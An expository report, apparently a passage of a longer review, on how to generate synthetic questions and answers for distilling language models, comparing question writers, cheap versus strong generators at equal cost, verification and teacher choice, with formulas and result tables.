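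Reinforcement learning shows the effect more exactly. Woodward and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method in which the student attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. An attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 8 of 32 attempts succeed, each correct one has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less so. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem.

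The student in this study solved 0.3% of the "hard" physics problems before training. If every hard problem had that success rate, about 91% of groups of 32 attempts would contain no correct answer. The true share would be higher, because success rates differ between problems and the student's few successes would fall on the easier of these hard problems. Woodward and colleagues trained the student on the easy problems instead. Its score rose from 39.4% to 54.1% on new easy problems and from 26.7% to 43.2% on medium ones, but reached only 1.2% on hard ones.

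### Training a writer for one student and one teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student can learn from a failed attempt if the teacher's probabilities show where it went wrong. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write questions that lead the student to produce such attempts.

They started with a copy of the student and trained it to write questions by reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the student answered each new question, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities at every token of the answer. The reward came mainly from adding up a score for each token:

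$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models over the tokens that either ranks highly, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale. The factor $\omega_t$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's top candidates. Suppose the student gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "four" 0.15, while the teacher gives "four" 0.9. The score is high because the two distributions differ and the teacher's top token is already among the student's top candidates. If the teacher had given 0.9 to a token outside those candidates, $\omega_t$ would be at most 0.1. Other terms in the reward discourage long responses and repetitive questions.

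The next table compares sources of questions for four pairs of models. The distillation method is the same for each source. Each score is an average over six math benchmarks, six code benchmarks or three simulated customer-service domains. Existing questions came from datasets for each subject.

| Source of questions | Math, 1.7B student, 4B teacher | Code, 4B student, 4B teacher | Code, 4B student, 30B teacher | Tool use, 4B student, 4B teacher |
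|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 25.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 14.4 |
| Student, without training as a writer | 41.1 | 33.5 | 29.5 | 37.3 |
| Existing questions | 43.0 | 34.5 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Student, trained as a writer | 46.2 | 39.6 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| Teacher's own score | 48.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

Training the question generator helped in every case, most clearly in code. In tool use, distillation with any of these questions produced most of the improvement, and the trained generator beat existing ones by 1.5 points on a test of only 100 tasks. The 30-billion-parameter teacher is much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter one but produced a worse student, even with questions generated for that teacher and student.

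Sun and colleagues tested a simpler approach, having the teacher write the questions, on the code pair with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. They compared a writer based on the student with one based on the teacher, each with and without training for the pair. Without training, the teacher-based writer did better on two of three benchmarks, but neither untrained writer matched the trained student-based writer. Training also improved the teacher-based writer, but it did not consistently outperform the trained student-based writer.

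Strength alone did not replace training for the pair in this test, but the test was narrow. The teacher had the same number of parameters as the student, so the result doesn't show how a much larger model would do. The plots of scores during training include no measure of variation between runs. The teacher also influenced the student-based writer, because the teacher's probabilities determined the reward.

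A separate experiment suggests that the reward measures something useful. Sun and colleagues took 1,500 existing math questions and updated the student once on each, always from the same starting point. After each update, they measured how much closer the student's probabilities had moved to the teacher's on other questions. The correlation between disagreement on a question and this improvement was 0.73, or 0.39 after they controlled for response length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty.

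They also sorted existing questions into five sets by score and trained students on each. Average accuracy rose from 41.1% with the lowest-scoring set to 43.5% with the fourth, then fell to 43.1% with the highest. A question's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to its score. In one example, a short counting problem had a higher average score per token than a longer geometry problem, although the student got both wrong.

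Other recent work makes the value of careful selection less certain. According to the review in *Ask to Distill*, Hou and colleagues found that a small set of hard questions could match a much larger dataset, and Fu and colleagues recovered much of the full gain with a single question. Wang and colleagues found that the best questions depend on the pair of models, but that targeted selection did not consistently beat random choice.

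### Tasks for agents

Tasks for agents are harder to write than questions because they also need a working environment. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of such tasks. For each source, the same teacher, GLM-4.7, attempted the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 of the resulting trajectories. The students scored from 0% to 32.3% on SWE-bench Verified-100, a set of 100 real software problems, and from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

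Much of the 30-point spread reflects subject matter. The four best sources for SWE-bench consist of problems to fix in software projects, which is what the benchmark tests. The best source for Terminal-Bench was a collection of questions from SuperUser, a help site for computer users, but the student trained on it scored only 13.3% on SWE-bench. Whether a person or a program wrote the tasks mattered less, since two of the four best sources overall were synthetic and two were written by people. Three sources labeled as easy, medium and hard versions of one curriculum gave nearly equal averages of 9.7%, 9.1% and 10.0%.

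Raoof and colleagues then had a model rewrite tasks by adding constraints, making them harder or combining tasks from different sources. None of these methods beat the original tasks on average. Making tasks harder cut the SWE-bench score from 20.7% to 10.7%, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. That drop is too large to call noise, though the researchers describe the differences as within noise. Perhaps the teacher failed more of the harder tasks and its failed attempts entered the training data.

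Selecting from the existing tasks worked better. The researchers had GPT-5 respond to each task and kept the tasks with the longest responses. The student's average over three benchmarks rose to 17.4%, from 14.1% with a random selection. This doesn't show that harder tasks are better, because keeping the tasks with the *shortest* responses also raised the average, to 16.0%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The researchers used GPT-5 only to measure the tasks in this experiment, and a strong solver isn't always a good teacher. In a separate comparison of five teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest solver but produced the weakest student.

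Rewriting tasks did help once the dataset grew. One of the best sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 different tasks, and collecting more attempts at the same tasks brought no clear improvement between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. When a model rewrote the Tezos tasks into more than 21,000 versions, a 32-billion-parameter student kept improving over that range, gaining 7.7 points on SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The researchers also changed how often each task appeared, so rewriting may not account for all of the gain. Still, rewriting seems to help when it adds variety to a limited set of tasks, but not when it makes tasks harder and there are already enough of them.

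The best tasks also depend on the training method, so a ranking of question writers based on one method may not hold for another. For supervised fine-tuning, pymethods2test, a source of short Python exercises, ranked 85th of 95. In reinforcement learning, a source with the same name ranked first of eight and raised a student's average from 15.1% to 21.7%. SWE-smith, the best source for fine-tuning, left that average unchanged, perhaps because the student had already trained on SWE-smith trajectories.

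### Does the author's knowledge limit the student?

A student trained by reinforcement learning is never shown the solutions of the model that wrote its problems, but Woodward and colleagues argue that this model's ability still limits what the student can learn. They describe reinforcement learning on problems from a stronger model as an indirect form of distillation. The student keeps its own style of reasoning, but the problems contain only physics within the stronger model's ability.

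The argument is strongest when the model that writes the questions also supplies the answer key, as in their study. For each problem, Gemini wrote a reference solution as a Python function, and a program compared its outputs with those of the student's function on several inputs. This checks whether the student's answers match Gemini's, so a correct answer would get no reward if Gemini had made a mistake.

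To catch such mistakes, the researchers had GPT-5 attempt every problem and kept only those it solved. After this filter and an earlier quality check, 76% of the easy problems remained, 66% of the medium ones and 42% of the hard ones. The filter removes a problem whether GPT-5 failed because the answer key was wrong, the wording was unclear or the problem was too hard, so GPT-5's ability partly limits the dataset by design. The researchers reason that a problem too hard for GPT-5 would also be too hard for their small student, which is sensible for a student that solves about 1% of the hard set.

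This limit does not always apply, because a model can pose a problem that it cannot solve if a program can check the student's answer. For example, the model can state a mathematical conjecture without knowing a proof, and a proof checker can verify any proof that the student finds. The model can also ask for a faster version of a program, which can be checked with tests and a timer.

Many software tasks already work partly this way. Raoof and colleagues describe how the creators of datasets such as SWE-smith take a working project and choose or create a change that makes some of its tests fail. The student has to make those tests pass again. A model can introduce a fault even if it couldn't find a similar one in unfamiliar code, and the tests check the student's repair without the model having to grade it.

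Even with a good verifier, the generator can still limit training. It determines the topics, and it has to write problems that the student sometimes solves, or GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A generator that is weak in a subject may also be bad at estimating which problems the student can solve.

The physics results also weaken the idea that the student's new ability must come from the model that wrote the problems. After training on the easy problems, the student improved from 25.7% to 31.4% on TPBench, a private set of physics problems written by people. Woodward and colleagues had a model classify the student's mistakes on the 20 problems where it had improved most. Major factual errors, which included misread problems, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. Training gave the student only problem statements and a reward for correct answers. Much of the physics it now recalled correctly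 was probably already in the student, and training made the student more likely to use it.

None of this tests the limit directly, because the student remained far weaker than the models that wrote and checked its problems. A direct test would be to train a student on problems that the model that wrote them cannot solve but an independent verifier can grade, and then see whether the student solves new problems of that kind.

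## Correct answers and their price

Suppose a strong generator solves 8,000 of 10,000 questions and a weak one solves 3,000. Checking against an answer key and discarding the wrong answers leaves 5,000 fewer training examples from the weak generator, and most of the missing ones are harder questions. The larger supply of correct answers is the most obvious advantage of a strong generator, and in some experiments with small students it accounts for most of the benefit. But a weak generator usually costs less per attempt, so the same money buys more attempts.

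### What repeated attempts can recover

Suppose a generator solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. It fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this number over all the questions is the generator's coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 30 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
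|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 26% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 10% |

A generator with a 10% success rate needs seven attempts to have about the same chance of producing at least one correct answer as a generator with a 50% success rate has in one attempt. At a 1% success rate it needs 69 attempts, and at 0.01% about 6,900, which is more than any ordinary budget would cover.

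Real datasets contain problems from all these rows, so coverage rises quickly and then slows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. On each problem, the chance of having no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. The average over problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law $k^{-b}$, because a small group of problems had success rates close to zero. If $b$ is 0.5, halving the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many attempts.

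Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many problems a model gets right at least once as the number of attempts per problem grows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 82.9% of a sample of MATH problems right with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The 57% probably overstates what such a model could teach, since many MATH answers are small numbers that it could guess in 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems where guessing is much harder, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

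In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) chose the teacher that solved the most training items. Each item asked for the shortest time to complete a plan, such as making a salad, when some steps can happen at once. With four attempts per item, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 91.9% of the 1,373 items and QwQ-32B solved 79.3%. The researchers then gave the DeepSeek model more attempts at the roughly 111 items it had not solved, up to 64 per round, with five solved examples in the prompt. This brought the number of items with correct answers to 1,363.

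A limit of 6,000 tokens per response may have decided the choice between the two candidates, which have the same number of parameters. The limit penalizes models that write long traces or repeat themselves, and QwQ-32B repeated itself more often. The researchers didn't report training students on QwQ-32B's answers. Guha and colleagues got their best students from QwQ-32B, although they compared it with different teachers.

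### Comparing generators at equal cost

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, argued that a fair comparison of generators should fix the budget instead of the number of answers. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to generate one token. For $n$ questions, $S$ samples per question and $W$ tokens per sample, the total is

$$\text{cost} = n \times S \times W \times 2P$$

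Setting the costs of a weak and a strong model equal gives

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

A model with 9 billion parameters therefore yields three samples for each one from a model with 27 billion. This ratio holds only if both models' solutions are the same length. If the smaller model's solutions were three times as long, the two models would yield the same number of samples.

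For a single question, the formulas give two break-even points. Let the cheap model have $r$ attempts for each attempt by the expensive one. It produces more correct solutions on average if $p_{\text{weak}} > p_{\text{strong}}/r$. It is more likely to produce at least one if

$$(1-p_{\text{weak}})^r < 1-p_{\text{strong}}$$

and this condition is the same for any budget. Take $r = 3$ and a question that the strong model solves 60% of the time. The weak model produces more correct solutions if its success rate is above 20%, but it needs about 26% to have the better chance of solving the question at all. In between, it gives the student more solutions but leaves more questions without any.

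### The Gemma experiments

Bansal and colleagues compared Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH and the 7,500 in GSM8K. In the low-budget runs, the 9B model had three attempts per problem and the 27B model had one. In the high-budget runs, the models had 30 and 10. The researchers used an answer key to remove wrong answers. They defined diversity as the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The table compares the smaller model's data with the larger model's.

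| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The advantage in coverage shrank as the budget grew, because additional attempts help the larger model too. The advantage in diversity did not.

The smaller model's solutions more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. People who checked 50 solutions from each model found that the rate of these false positives was 7% higher on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. The difference on MATH is no more than about four solutions, but a similar trend appeared when Gemini 1.5 Pro checked 500 solutions.

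The researchers then trained three models on each dataset. Gemma-7B had generated neither dataset, so training it on either one was ordinary distillation. Gemma2-9B learned either from its own solutions (self-improvement) or from the 27B model's. Gemma2-27B learned either from its own solutions or from the 9B model's, which the researchers call weak-to-strong improvement. The next table shows the relative gain in accuracy from using the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's.

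| Model trained | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about equal |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These gains are modest. For a model that scores 35%, a 6% relative gain is about two percentage points, or ten of the 500 MATH test problems. Any single entry could be noise, and the entries aren't independent, because all three models trained on the same few datasets. Still, the cheaper data never did worse on these two benchmarks.

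With one attempt from each generator, the result reversed and the 27B model's data produced better students. The stronger generator's data is better at equal numbers of samples but worse at equal compute, which may explain why earlier studies favored strong generators.

Extra coverage and extra diversity both contributed. The researchers reduced the 30-sample dataset to one correct solution per problem, which kept its coverage but cut its diversity from 11 solutions to 1. Students trained on this reduced dataset did worse, and those trained on data from only one attempt per problem, which covered 27% of the problems, did worse still. The cheaper generator's advantage was also larger when training problems were scarce. With only 500, the three gains on MATH rose to 12.9%, 11.4% and 5.1%.

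Guha and colleagues found a compatible result using much longer reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They kept the dataset at 31,600 examples and varied the number of answers per question. In science, after duplicate questions were removed, student models averaged 36.2% with 16 answers per question and 35.0% with more questions and one answer to each. Results in mathematics and code also gave no reason to prefer more questions. It is therefore worth generating multiple answers to the same question, at least up to 16.

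### When the check lets errors through

More attempts don't make the surviving answers more reliable. Suppose each attempt at a programming task gives correct code with probability $p$, and wrong code that still passes the tests with probability $f$. Among the programs that pass, the wrong share is

$$\frac{f}{p+f}$$

The share of wrong code in the dataset doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A strong model with $p = 60\%$ and $f = 2\%$ leaves 3% wrong code, while a weak model with $p = 10\%$ and $f = 5\%$ leaves 33%.

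Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They kept programs that passed the tests of two coding benchmarks, then ran much more thorough tests on them. More of the programs kept from weaker models were wrong. Some weaker models' filtered programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help more than further sampling. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same problem to limit training data made by rejection sampling, but they did not measure students trained on the programs.

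In mathematics, the false positives did little visible harm to the trained models. Bansal and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the models' reasoning, and those trained on the 9B model's data had no more false positives than the others.

Having no answer key at all was more serious. More than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and students trained on unfiltered solutions did slightly better when these came from the 27B model. The 27B model kept a slight lead when a language model judged the solutions and reduced the share of wrong ones to about 25%. The smaller Gemma model's advantage therefore depended on a good verifier. Guha and colleagues saw no benefit from filtering, but their usual generator, DeepSeek-R1, was far stronger than these Gemma models, so its unfiltered answers probably contained fewer errors.

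Results on code were mixed, even with tests. Bansal and colleagues used Gemma2-9B and the 27B model to generate solutions to 324 short Python problems. At the high budget, the two models had similar coverage. Gemma-7B learned more from the 27B model's programs, while Gemma2-9B learned more from its own.

### Prices instead of parameters

When model sizes aren't public, buyers must compare prices. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost \$10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and \$0.30 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Bansal and colleagues generated 35 Flash solutions for every Pro solution to each MATH problem. Coverage was 81% with Flash and 61.1% with Pro, and the three Gemma models gained 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9% from training on the Flash data. Even five Flash solutions, which together cost a seventh as much as one Pro solution, gave 69% coverage and produced better students than the Pro data.

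A single attempt per problem puts the expensive model at its greatest disadvantage, since its second and third attempts would have raised its coverage most. The price-matched experiment didn't test a larger budget. Flash kept its lead without an answer key, unlike Gemma2-9B. Between 40% and 48% of the unfiltered Gemini solutions were wrong, and two of the three students trained without filtering did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

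Two other studies from 2024 also favored cheaper models:

- Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50,000 new problems with answers, for 3.4 times less money than 10,000 from GPT-4o. The larger dataset gave a better student in mathematics and instruction following. Here the extra money went into new questions as well as new answers.
- On the Lite version of SWE-bench, Brown and colleagues paid \$10.80 for five attempts per problem by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and at least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of the problems. One attempt each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost \$51 and solved 26.7%.

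These prices are out of date and include each company's margin, so the ratio of 35 is a poor guide to today's models. The method still applies if the buyer compares the price of a whole response. Comparing whole responses matters more for reasoning models, because two models with the same price per token can write traces of very different lengths.

### Harder problems and newer models

Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal compute. The smaller model always had higher coverage on MATH, GSM8K and formal proofs, but the larger one was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. Harder tasks have more questions in the bottom rows of the first table.

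Long reasoning traces can matter for the same reason. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) assigns each question to whichever of several teachers best suits the question and the student. Only a small share of questions went to teachers that write long traces. When those questions were given instead to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong model that writes short solutions, it solved 7.4% of them, and the 3-billion-parameter student's average score fell by 1.3%. The short-answer model probably solves a few of these questions reliably and almost never solves the rest, so 30 attempts at each would solve fewer than the 90% expected if every question had a 7.4% success rate.

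Cheap generators have failed by wider margins in specialized work. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to prove that programs written in Rust are correct. The model solved 39% of the test tasks within 100 attempts when its training records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% when they came from the lightweight o4-mini. The experiment used the same procedure for both generators but didn't match their costs, so buying more records from o4-mini might have narrowed the gap.

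*ChartVerse* (2026) comes closer to comparing teachers at equal compute, using questions about charts. An 8-billion-parameter student scored higher with 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher than with 600,000 from a 30-billion-parameter one. Both teachers use only part of their parameters for each token, and the larger one needs roughly seven to ten times as much compute per token. The two datasets didn't take exactly the same compute to generate, but if the teachers' responses were equally long, the smaller dataset took at least as much as the larger one.

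In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), larger generators produced more accurate data than a smaller model from the student's own family, which needed 63% to 77% less compute, but they taught the student no better. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's text being closer to the student's.

Limiting how much a strong generator thinks can also make it cheaper. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used Gemini 3 models to carry out tasks on websites, and the teacher succeeded more often in all six test environments with a smaller thinking budget. With that setting, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 69–85% of the tasks, depending on the environment, and Gemini 3 Flash on 17–53%. Flash would need at most five times as many attempts to get the same number of successes. If a Flash attempt costs less than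 a fifth as much, Flash produces more successful records for the money, though perhaps on fewer different tasks.

None of these later experiments repeats the exact equal-compute design with long reasoning traces, so the evidence for the Gemma result is still strongest for short math solutions.

### When to buy from the cheaper generator

The expected price of one correct answer is the price of an attempt divided by its success rate. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with a strong model and 1 cent with a weak one:

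| Questions | Strong model solves | Weak model solves | Price per correct answer, strong | Price per correct answer, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 11 cents | 2 cents |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 17 cents | 10 cents |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 33 cents | 100 cents |

The weak model is better value for the easy and medium questions, and the strong model is better value for the hard ones. If the weak model's responses were twice as long, its medium answers would cost 20 cents, and the strong model would be better value for the medium questions too.

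An average success rate doesn't show these differences. A buyer can find them by running both generators several times on a few hundred questions and calculating the price per correct answer at each level of difficulty. The cheap model is a good choice when it solves most kinds of question at least occasionally, a reliable answer key or test suite exists, and new questions are hard to get, so that several solutions to each one are useful. Without a reliable check, its lower success rate puts more wrong answers into the dataset, which may outweigh the saving.

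The correct answers can come from more than one model. A cheap model can attempt every question, and a strong one can then attempt those left unsolved. Mixing the two at random is less promising. Bansal and colleagues spent half of the high budget on each Gemma model, and the mixture covered 68.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 70.7% for the 9B model alone. Two of the three models they trained did worse with the mixture.

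Different models can also handle different steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) used the inexpensive DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning traces and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate them into formal logic, which requires strict formatting. Claude converted 68.9% of a sample of 103 traces perfectly, more than either open model in the comparison. The researchers note that the open models could produce equivalent data from a larger pool of traces, since the only difference is that more of their attempts are discarded.

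## Whether a teacher's benchmark score predicts its students' scores

A teacher with a higher benchmark score supplies correct answers to more of the hard questions. Its solutions might also be better to learn from. Several groups tested this by giving different teachers the same questions and training the same student on each teacher's solutions.

### Eleven teachers and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 55 teacher-student pairs. Eleven reasoning models with 4 to 671 billion parameters each solved the same 5,000 math problems three times, producing three datasets per teacher. The problems came from school contests, olympiads and the MATH dataset. The researchers fine-tuned five students on every dataset and averaged the three results for each pair. The scores are average accuracies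 on four math benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier contest AMC 2023, and a 500-problem sample of MATH. The table shows three of the five students.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
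| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 42.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 49B | 82.3 | 72.2 | 48.3 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
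| Magistral-Small | 24B | 71.0 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 30.6 |
| **Rank correlation with teacher's score** | | | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

The last row is a calculation made here from the scores above it. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of teachers, and $d$ is the difference between a teacher's rank by its own score and its rank by its student's score. A $\rho$ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they have no relationship. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the squared differences add up to 112, so $\rho = 1 - 672/1320 = 0.49$. The same calculation gives 0.34 for the fourth student, Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.24 for the fifth, Qwen-3-4B. The paper's figures, printed without signs, are close to these. The largest discrepancy is for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the paper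 has 0.13, apparently because its tables give two different scores for DeepSeek-R1's student, 47.3 and 47.8.

The choice of teacher matters, since the 7-billion-parameter student scored anywhere from 35.2 to 52.0 depending on its teacher. But neither the teacher's own score nor its size helps much in making that choice. The smallest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, produced a better student than DeepSeek-R1 in four of five cases (though one of these leads was only 0.1 points) and came within 0.3 points in the fifth.

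A crude measure of the text predicted the students' scores better than either, with an average correlation of 0.65. It combines a response's length with the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". The rank-surprisal ratio, the paper's proposed measure of how well a trace suits a particular student, had an average correlation of 0.86.

### How much the grid can rule out

With only eleven teachers, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.62 to be significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the five does. But the grid can't rule out a moderate benefit from stronger teachers, because a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere between roughly −0.6 and 0.6.

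All 11 teachers also score above 70, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, a correlation $r$ among models in general becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

in a selected group, where $u$ is the spread of teacher scores in the group divided by the spread among all models. With $r = 0.8$ and a third of the spread, $r'$ is only 0.41. Nobody would conclude from the grid that a model scoring 20 could replace one scoring 90.

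The design also removes most of strong teachers' advantage in supplying correct answers. Each teacher supplied exactly 5,000 traces per dataset, and Yang, Lai and colleagues did not filter out those with wrong answers. The share of correct answers ranged from 77.6% to 85.9% across teachers, a spread of about 8 points, compared with 21 points on the benchmarks.

The teachers' errors probably don't explain the ranking. In a related experiment, each student trained on 5,000 traces picked from all the teachers by the rank-surprisal ratio. Removing traces with wrong answers before the selection, for problems that had at least one correct trace, lowered the students' average score from 51.3 to 50.7.

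Differences in style between model families are a more serious complication, because they could hide a real benefit of teacher strength. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 wrote traces averaging 2,500 to 3,800 tokens, while every other teacher averaged at least 8,700. For four of the five students, the three lowest scores came from the three teachers with short traces. The five teachers from the Qwen family (including QwQ-32B) allow a rough check. Among them, the correlation between teacher and student scores is zero for the 14-billion-parameter student and negative for the other four, at about −0.8 for both Qwen-2.5 students. Five teachers are too few to prove much, but there is no sign of a hidden benefit. Of the two GPT-OSS models, the weaker one, with 20 billion parameters, produced the better result for all five students.

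The ranking could also depend on the size of the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 28.2 after training on traces from any single teacher. It scored 41.5 after training on all the teachers' datasets combined, 55,000 traces in total, so for this student having more examples mattered more than the choice among good teachers. The other students gained much less from the larger dataset, and two scored lower than they had with their best single teacher.

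### QwQ-32B against DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of a weaker teacher producing a better student comes from Guha and colleagues, who compared QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. They had each teacher answer math, code or science questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers at a time. They describe DeepSeek-R1 as stronger than QwQ-32B because it averages 65.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 64.2. The comparison changes when the results are split by subject. The teachers' scores in this table are averages calculated for this report over the same benchmarks the students took.

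| Subject of questions and tests | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1's student | QwQ-32B's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.1 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Code | 58.8 | 59.9 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Science | 83.0 | 67.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

In every subject, the teacher with the higher score produced the student with the higher score. DeepSeek-R1 leads overall because of science, which is also the subject where its student scored higher. Even that overall lead is doubtful, because a second table in the paper puts DeepSeek-R1's average at 63.4, below QwQ-32B's. The average is lower there mainly because the table lists DeepSeek-R1's score on one programming benchmark as 32.1 instead of 53.7.

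So the comparison is weak evidence that worse solvers make better teachers, but much stronger evidence that the size of a teacher's lead is a poor predictor of its students' gains. In math, a lead of about one point came with a student gain of nearly seven, several times the standard error, while in science a lead of more than 15 points came with a gain of one. QwQ-32B's answers also carried over better to other subjects. Students trained on its science answers averaged 62.1 on the math benchmarks, against 55.9 for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

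The exact size of QwQ-32B's advantage is uncertain. The paper's appendix reports lower scores for DeepSeek-R1's students, 62.5 in math and 19.2 in code. The code score has a large standard error of 3.4. QwQ-32B is ahead in both subjects with either set of numbers.

Phi-4 is a clearer example of a model that solves problems well but teaches badly. It scored 68.0 on AIME 2025, higher than both other teachers, but its student averaged only 49.0 in math. It was also the worst teacher for all five students in the 55-pair grid. The two groups used different students and questions, so Phi-4's poor results as a teacher are unlikely to be due to chance.

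Phi-4 scored below 4% on the three programming benchmarks because it usually left out the marker that the grading software uses to find the start of a program. Its student averaged 0.5%. These scores are almost no indication of how well either model programs, but a student can evidently pick up a formatting habit from its teacher that ruins its score.

### Three teachers with verified answers

Neither of those studies filtered out wrong answers. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) did so on a much larger scale in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*. They collected responses from three teachers to the same 1.89 million questions, sampling each teacher repeatedly until a response passed an automatic check. The three datasets therefore had the same questions and, by the standard of those checks, equally good answers. The student was the base version of Qwen2.5-32B.

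The teachers' own scores come from *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the report on one of the three models. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

| Teacher | AIME 2024: teacher | AIME 2024: student | AIME 2025: teacher | AIME 2025: student | LiveCodeBench: teacher | LiveCodeBench: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 65.9 |
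| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 57.0 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B was the strongest teacher on all three benchmarks, most clearly on AIME 2025, where it scored 7 points higher than AM-Thinking-v1. But its student scored 10 points lower than AM-Thinking-v1's. Correct answers to the same questions can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are as training data.

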